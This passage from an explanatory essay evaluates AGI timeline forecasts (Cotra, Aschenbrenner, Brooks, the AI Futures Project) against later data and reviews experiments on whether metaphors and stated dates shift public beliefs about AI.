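According to Alexander, only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote her forecast. It found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, and she rounded this down. Alexander adds that her date would still have been much too late if she had rounded up.

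In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended the model to account for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Alexander thinks 2043 now feels late too. John Crox's report card on Davidson's model used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, giving Alexander measurements that earlier forecasters had lacked.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It also argues that Kokotajlo improved the model mainly by discarding the biological anchors and using his own estimates.

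The two diagnoses are hard to tell apart because the forecast date depends on both the requirement and the speed. The medium anchor also moves from 2043 to 2033 if the speed stays at 0.5 and the requirement is 100,000 times smaller. Alexander has the better evidence because researchers have measured the speed, whereas nobody can measure the requirement until somebody builds the machine. For the same reason, nobody has shown that Cotra's requirement was right.

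Cotra's lifetime anchor has already been partly tested. At a growth rate of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute passed her adjusted median for that anchor, 10²⁸, in about 2025, yet the world economy is nowhere near growing at 30% a year. This counts against the anchor but doesn't refute it, because her estimate covered a wide range and economic growth could lag behind AI's abilities.

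Some readers suspect that Cotra chose a date first and fitted her model to it. When she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events. A critic noted that she listed about five adjustments, none of them simply faster algorithms, and concluded that a model with so many adjustable parts could be made to give whatever date sounded respectable. After looking into it, Alexander thought this less likely, because she had so little choice over the number that turned out to matter. Outsiders cannot settle the question of motive, but the general worry is fair and applies equally to models that now give 2027.

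### Aschenbrenner after one year and after two

Aschenbrenner's forecast is unusually easy to check, because he gave yearly figures. A year after he published it, a writer on LessWrong compared it with public data up to June 2025:

| Aschenbrenner's path to mid-2025 | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Training computation grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from GPT-4 | xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above the line, and recent OpenAI and Anthropic models a third to a half below it |
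| Algorithms add another 0.5 a year | About 0.55, with anything from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible |
| The largest cluster has about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| Companies invest about $300 billion in AI in 2025 | Four large companies planned about $320 billion of investment, not all of it for AI |
| A leading company's AI revenue reaches $10 billion a year by early 2025, then doubles every six months | Microsoft reached $13 billion in January, but growth was slower than the forecast |

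This is a good result, because most of the figures were within a factor of three and the quantities were growing by that much every year. The check also estimated what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, at about 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, but that figure is much weaker because it was based on task scores. No one has a reliable way to convert those into computation, and the writer described the conversion as unrigorous.

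The predictions in that table depended only on the growth trends. The school grades were meant to describe what machines could do with the extra computation, which the check did not cover. Aschenbrenner wrote that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They have gone well beyond that in mathematics and programming, but in the simulated kitchen and laundry described earlier they did worse than most children would.

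His main forecast, that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's whole job by 2027, is still unresolved. A year remains if he meant the end of 2027, and OpenAI so far claims only to have AI that can do an intern's work. The forecast looks much better now than it did in 2024, when many readers treated it as a sales pitch.

### Rodney Brooks keeps score

Few people grade their own forecasts in public as thoroughly as the roboticist Rodney Brooks. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Most give a "no earlier than" year, some add a "by" year, and a few are marked "not in my lifetime". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judges that they held up well and that he was slightly too optimistic overall.

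Brooks's best AI prediction was that the next big thing after deep learning would be generally accepted between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already written the key paper. Language models fit this if they count as a successor to deep learning, although they are a form of it. The key paper would then be the transformer paper, from 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the year.

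He says he based his dates on four decades of watching how fast new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy each move. He thinks people go wrong by assuming that one will move as fast as another. This is a choice of reference class, and it has worked well for his robot forecasts. He expected that before 2028 no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In 2026 he reported that nobody could reliably demonstrate a robot doing even one of these tasks.

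Brooks's record looks better than it is for two reasons. First, a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens too soon, so a pessimist who makes enough of them will get many right. Second, Brooks judges his own forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Most of Waymo's passengers would say they already use one. Brooks replies that remote staff can tell the cars what to do, so companies haven't delivered what they promised. He has a point about the technology, but a forecaster who had promised driverless taxis by 2025 would use the same facts to claim success.

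He is known for challenging claims of exponential growth, but he admits that he underestimated it in one case. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, an increase of about 38% a year.

Brooks's remaining AI predictions use animals and a child as increasingly demanding milestones. He expects no AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none with a six-year-old's understanding of its own existence or of people before 2050. By "ongoing existence" he means that no day repeats another, which is close to the lasting learning that Patel's saxophone pupil lacked. By this measure, systems that have solved a Millennium Prize problem are still below the level of a mouse. The comparisons describe the milestones but don't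 determine the years, which Brooks chose himself.

### A skewed record

Few forecasts of AGI have reached their target dates. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can tell which forecasters' 50% predictions come true about half the time.

The AGI forecasts that have come due are also a misleading sample. If AGI has not arrived, every forecast that put it before 2026 was too early, and no forecast can yet have proved too late. A tally starting with Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction would therefore contain only forecasts that were too early, even if most of those still open put AGI far too late. Narrower predictions don't have this problem, and many recent ones underestimated progress, including Caplan's bet and Cotra's January forecast of time horizons.

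Forecasts that seem right tend to become better known, which further distorts the record. If 75 people each named a different year from 2026 to 2100 and AGI arrived in that period, one of them would be exactly right, whatever their reasons, and people would probably remember that person. Moravec and Kurzweil are in this section partly because their dates now sound sensible. Many other people drew dates from the same comparisons, and no one has collected them all.

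### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts more than once. Its new model, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August the forecasters' dates had moved slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

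After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly define such a researcher as AI good enough that a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

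They reach the first date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for work delegated to AI | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each point on a benchmark index | July to December 2027 |
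| Use a simple model of AI research by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods in this table extend measurements rather than comparing AI to children, brains or airplanes. Agreement among them is less impressive than it would be if the measurements were independent, because most depend on what one company has reported or let METR see. The February date is the least convincing. When a model gives less than a 4% chance to something that then happens, the few runs that match may be the accurate ones, or the model may be wrong. The forecasters say they could not reach strong conclusions about which parts of the model had failed.

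Others have revised their forecasts less. Zvi gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and thinks many people were months late in adjusting to the evidence. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, credits the forecasters with some stunningly accurate predictions but argues that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of that scenario. Both can be right, because Naam's claim is about real tasks, while the calculation is about how fast AI is improving on well-specified ones.

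Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In his debate with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, he traced their disagreement to whether AI could keep finding better methods with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks it could, and that this feedback could deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives that a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

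Erdil's 2040 date is for all work, while Kokotajlo's 2027 date is for research on AI. A headline comparing the two dates could make the men sound 13 years apart, and it would repeat the confusion between milestones behind the gap between 2047 and 2116. Both men also gave odds that AI would be better than any human expert before 2029. One put them at about 20% and the other at more than 50%, and they agreed that this gap was not huge.

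Some of these forecasts can be checked within about a year. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, which anyone will be able to check by timing them. The arrival of the superhuman AI researcher will be harder to verify, because its definition depends on which staff a company would rather do without.

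## Whether comparisons change what the public believes

Finding out whether people change their minds when they hear that AI is like a student or an intern takes an experiment, because most of them, unlike forecasters, never publish predictions that can be checked later. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on metaphors in politics and a handful on how people describe AI. The results suggest that metaphors change people's minds less than many writers on metaphor assume.

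### The case for worrying about metaphors

*The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024), an article in *Science*, opens with a comparison by the neural network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski, who likened the arrival of large language models to a space alien suddenly turning up and talking to us. According to a commentary from the National Education Policy Center, Mitchell warns that sloppy ways of talking about AI have captured the imagination of the public and policymakers, and argues that people should choose metaphors that present AI as a computer simulating particular tasks.

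Following that advice would probably shift when people expect AGI, because someone who thinks of AI as simulating one task after another is likely to expect it later than someone who thinks of AI as a growing mind.

In the LawAI review of 55 analogies, Matthijs Maas argues more broadly that metaphors influence a technology at five points: what inventors build, what academics study, what gets onto the political agenda, how policymakers see their options, and how legislators and judges treat the technology. For example, some historians credit the phrase "computer on wheels" with keeping engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors canceled its EV1. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists have called the software a sophisticated collage tool, which makes it sound like a copying machine. Defenders have replied that it is more like an art inspector who takes every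 possible measurement of a painting, an activity that sounds legal.

These examples show that people argue over metaphors, but they are weak evidence that metaphors change minds. The artists were already suing when they chose the collage comparison, and engineers who liked electric cars had good reason to adopt a flattering name for them. To separate cause from effect, researchers have to randomly assign people to hear different metaphors.

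### A beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical statistics in both versions. The researchers then asked what Addison should do and sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (better schools, less poverty).

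They ran five versions in all, the last four with adults online:

| Version | Beast group choosing enforcement | Virus group choosing enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor runs through the report | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but readers first give a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence; readers choose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
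| One word in the last sentence; readers choose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

The third row rules out the simplest explanation, that the word "beast" puts people in a fierce mood. The word had an effect only when the report said that crime *was* a beast. This fits Gentner's account, in which people carry over connected relations, such as that people hunt and cage beasts because beasts attack.

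The last two rows suggest that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read afterwards. If that is right, a comparison at the start of an article about AI will influence readers more than the same comparison at the end. But each of these groups had fewer than 100 people, so the difference between the two rows is not very reliable.

Almost none of the students noticed the metaphor's influence. When asked which part of the report had affected them most, only 3% named the metaphor, and most pointed to the statistics. According to the paper, one metaphor could produce larger differences of opinion than the existing gap between Democrats and Republicans.

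LawAI adds the qualification that most people still favored enforcement when crime was described as a virus, which is true of the first two rows. In the second version, though, the researchers also asked what police officers were for, because some people who wanted more police were thinking of prevention. After the researchers accounted for this, support for enforcement fell to 37% in the virus group, compared with 59% in the beast group.

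### The replication dispute

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) doubted the result in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*. They pointed out that the version meant to contain only one metaphorical word also contained other metaphors. It said the city had been "in good shape" and its "defense systems" had weakened, phrases that suit either an animal attack or an infection. The original study also had no group that read a version without metaphors, so nobody could tell whether the beast, the virus or both had influenced people.

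The researchers added a version that called crime a "problem" and another set of texts without the supporting metaphors. In two of their four experiments, they also asked participants for their views beforehand. Participants ranked five policies that Thibodeau and Boroditsky had used in a follow-up to their first study, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013). The researchers then counted how many of each participant's top two policies were about enforcement.

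The metaphor made no difference in any of the four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 Americans, the average was 1.05 out of 2 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain problem. What did seem to matter was reading about crime at all. In the first two experiments, people leaned further towards enforcement afterwards, whichever version they had read. (Even this is uncertain, because the question beforehand was about crime in the country's top ten cities and the one afterwards was about a single city in trouble.)

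In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that people's view of one of the five policies, which called for developing neighborhood watch programs and doing more community outreach, had changed. In 2011, people had rated it as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, and both teams had counted it that way. By 2014, people rated it as closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they found the original effect in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one of their own.

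The figures they published for the two experiments combined make it possible to check how much depends on that policy:

| First choice | Beast group (423 people) | Virus group (453 people) |
|---|---|---|
| More patrols or longer sentences | 34% | 30% |
| Neighborhood watch and outreach | 20% | 32% |
| Better schools, or welfare and jobs | 46% | 39% |

If neighborhood watch counts as reform, 34% of the beast group chose enforcement, compared with 30% of the virus group. Counting it as enforcement reverses the result, with 54% of the beast group and 61% of the virus group choosing enforcement. If it is left out, the difference disappears, and 43% of the remaining people in each group chose enforcement. The virus group was also less likely than the beast group to pick schools or the economy, the clearest examples of reform. The new classification of neighborhood watch as reform is defensible,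 but the whole result depends on it.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment with two options, more patrols or better schools. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. They reported a statistically significant effect, based on how many answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly is less convincing, because with about 260 people in each group, a gap that large would appear around 8% of the time even if the metaphor had no effect.

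In the same experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap of 22 points. The gap between the metaphors was 8 points, so the metaphor's effect appeared to be about a third as large as that of party loyalty, though it had once seemed larger.

A review covering many subjects besides crime found more support for the idea that metaphors change what people believe. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 results from political experiments with 34,783 participants. Metaphors shifted beliefs and attitudes compared with plain language, though such effects tend to be small and vary a lot between studies.

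The shift was larger when the metaphor organized the whole message than when it came from individual words. For example, news coverage can treat an election as a race by concentrating on who is ahead, without using phrases like "running neck and neck". The idea of growing up organizes Aschenbrenner's whole account of progress in the same way, so his school ladder might have more influence than a single word like "beast". But a story about who is ahead in the polls also contains different facts than a story about policy, so some of the larger effect may come from the facts rather than the metaphor.

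### Describing AI as if it were a person

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analyzed responses from 815 Americans who answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. For each subject, the researchers wrote two versions with the same information but different wording. In one version, readers were told that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

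They measured 13 opinions, such as who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace workers. They judged the results with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that something has no effect, rather than just failing to find one.

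With both subjects combined, the results favored no effect of human-like wording for 12 of the 13 opinions and were inconclusive for the other. The inconclusive result is relevant to timelines because it concerned whether AI will be at least as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years. Among people who read about language models, there was weak evidence that the wording affected this answer. Chance alone would produce about one weak result among 13, and there was no such evidence for the similar question about doctors, so this is only a reason to run a better test.

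A fifth group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including a warning that it might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. This group did become much more negative about AI's effect on society. The results were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. The group also lost confidence in safety testing, although the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, which could account for part of that shift.

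The alarming articles did not make people expect AI to replace more human work. On the combined measure of that belief, the data fit no change about seven times better than a change. People can evidently become more worried about AI without expecting it to take over jobs sooner. Researchers who want to know whether a comparison affects timelines therefore have to ask people about dates, not just about worry or trust.

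Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text says matters more than whether it uses human-like language. That is reasonable for the wording they tested, but it doesn't settle the question for analogies. The word "thinks" attributes an ability to a model, while saying that a model was in preschool in 2019 and high school in 2023 also implies how fast it is progressing and what stage comes next. Those implications are closer to content than to style.

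### Telling people the date

If a comparison works by implying a date, stating the date might work at least as well. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of stating a date in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, by 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, and gave a fourth group no date.

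The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that forecasts with nearer dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When the researchers combined the groups, reading any of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment somewhat but did not change views on policy.

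When each forecast group was compared separately with the group given no date, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a claim that disruption was imminent. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A significant result in only one group also doesn't show that the three forecast groups differed from one another. With about 600 people in each group, the forecasts may have had similar, small effects.

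People may have been right to ignore the 2026 date. The year is almost over, and AI has not replaced workers across the professions that the forecast described. People who have lived through earlier predictions of mass unemployment may reasonably wait for evidence beyond another prediction.

The experiment also leaves open whether analogies could change beliefs. Menon and Zhang gave people a conclusion attributed to experts, with some description of the technology behind it, whereas an analogy gives people a way to reach the conclusion themselves. Someone who doubts an expert's date may still accept that a high-schooler will be in graduate school a few years later. If the 2026 forecast lacked credibility, a good analogy might supply it, whether or not the forecast was well founded.

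### Which message people would act on

Campaigners have also asked what to say if they want the public to do something about AI. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and the risk of human extinction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message came up about three times per person on average.

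Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst. A message's theme made more difference than its presentation, which fits Hou and colleagues' conclusion that content matters more than style.

This method ranks the 18 messages but can't show that any of them changed anyone's mind, because one would finish first and another last whether all of them were persuasive or none was. The paper, written partly by people at organizations that want to mobilize the public, presents the result as advice on how to do it.

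The other experiments suggest caution about both the top and bottom of the ranking. Jobs came first, but Menon and Zhang found that forecasts of job losses did not increase support for any policy they asked about. A possible reason is that people in the campaigners' focus groups cared about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and seldom connected it with politics. In Hou and colleagues' study, several pages on the catastrophic risks of AI changed opinions, even though extinction came last in the ranking. Extinction may sound far-fetched in a single sentence but not in a longer explanation.

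The ranking gives people who explain AI timelines a reason not to measure success by attention. Shumer's comparison of AI with Covid reached tens of millions of people, which shows that people found it worth sharing, but we can't tell from the number of views whether it changed many of their forecasts or hardly any.

### The public's own comparisons

People also come up with comparisons of their own. From May 2023 to August 2024, a team at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain why. Gaps in the collection left 12 months of data. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, sorted 11,790 usable answers into 20 main groups with the help of language-analysis software. These are some of them:

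| AI is like a… | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Less common |
| Assistant | 8% | More common |
| Computer | 7% | Less common |
| Library | 5% | Less common |
| Child | 4% | More common |
| Teacher | 3% | More common |
| Friend | 2% | More common |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

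The brain, the assistant or employee, and the child, which experts also use to explain timelines, together account for just over a fifth of the answers. Tools, search engines, computers and libraries account for nearly a third. These comparisons imply no timeline, because people don't expect a tool to develop the way a child grows up or an assistant earns promotion. If comparisons do affect expectations, people who think of AI as a tool may be slower to expect large changes, whatever date they hear from an expert.

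The survey can't confirm this, because it collected metaphors for how AI works, not for how fast it is improving. Even the people who compared AI to a child may not have been thinking about progress. One wrote that AI absorbs what is around it and eventually does things on its own, which does imply progress. But another wrote that it "needs to learn, but is happy to provide output and is proud of it".

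Over the period, the share of answers that described AI in human terms rose by 34%. The answers also became 41% warmer, by the researchers' measure, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. The drop in implied competence is surprising, because models improved greatly over the same period. It could mean that people who had used a chatbot had noticed its mistakes. But the software that scored the answers was sometimes badly wrong. It rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold, so small changes in the averages may not mean much.

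People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less, but the link was modest. Age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust. The choice of comparison explained another 3%, and the warmth, competence and humanness of the wording added a further 6%.

The causation could run either way. Thinking of AI as a thief might make an illustrator distrust it, or an illustrator who had lost work to it might call it a thief. Everyone also wrote their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so writing it could have influenced their answers. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show how metaphors affect behavior.

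Public forecasts of AI progress can be very early. Respondents to the 2023 AIMS survey, which tracks American attitudes to AI, gave a median forecast of two years for AGI and five years for AI that has feelings. AI researchers that year gave a median date of 2047 for machines able to do every task.

Different ideas of what AGI means probably explain at least part of the gap of more than 20 years. Few people who expected AGI by 2025 can have meant that machines would be able to replace every surgeon and plumber by then. They may have pictured something closer to a very good chatbot, and by that standard they were about right. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here.

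If people already expected AGI soon, that would also help explain Menon and Zhang's result. Anyone who thought AGI was two years away would have learned little from hearing in March 2024 that transformative AI would come in 2026.

### How to test a timeline analogy

The experiments on AI varied the wording, the date or the theme. None of them gave different people different comparisons for AI progress and then asked when they expected it to reach a particular milestone. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run:

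1. Everyone reads the same one-page account of AI progress since 2019, with the same examples and figures.
2. The account opens with a different comparison for each of five groups: a student, an employee, a brain, an epidemic, or a boat crossing an ocean of unknown width. A sixth group reads a version of equal length with no comparison.
3. Everyone gives the chance that AI will reach a clearly described milestone by 2030, 2040 and 2060. Patel's example of AI doing a small business's taxes would work well.
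4. The researchers ask again a month later.

The comparison comes first because the crime study suggested that a metaphor affects how people read the facts only if it precedes them. The sixth group is there to address Steen and colleagues' criticism of the original study. The question needs a concrete milestone, because otherwise a comparison might change what people think "AGI" means without changing what they expect from the technology. Every group also needs to be asked for the chances by the same fixed years, because even experts give different dates when the question takes a different form.

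The comparisons should also affect forecasts in different ways. If listeners apply the timeline of the thing AI is compared to, the student and epidemic comparisons should lead them to forecast earlier dates. The ocean comparison should lead people who accept that the distance is unknown to give more weight to both early and late dates. An experiment in which participants gave only a single year could miss that effect completely.

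The number of people needed depends on how strong the effect is. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

| Difference between two groups | Example | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18 points | The first crime experiment, 74% and 56% | About 110 |
| 8 points | The 2015 crime experiment, 61% and 53% | About 660 |
| 5 points | 50% and 45% | About 1,560 |

Six groups of 1,560 would total nearly 9,400 people. Steen and colleagues paid their American participants a dollar each, and at that rate the study would cost under $10,000 before fees. Comparing every group with every other would produce some differences by chance, so the researchers would have to say in advance which differences they expected.

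Repetition is harder to study. People meet the same comparisons for years, in headlines, podcasts and conversations, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that effects too small to find in one sitting might build up. How far they build up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose that reading a comparison once a week raises the share of people who expect AGI by 2030 by 2 percentage points each time. If half of the accumulated effect fades between readings, it levels off at 4 points:

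2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

If only a tenth fades, the effect levels off at 20 points, about as large as the gap between Republicans and Democrats over police patrols. In this example the rate of fading matters more than the size of the first effect, and a single-session experiment can't measure that rate.

A longer study could send people a weekly newsletter about AI for three months, with the same news in every version but a different recurring comparison. One group should get a mixture of comparisons, because that is what most readers encounter. Someone who hears AI compared to a fast-growing child and then to a monkey climbing a tree may end up with about the same beliefs as before.
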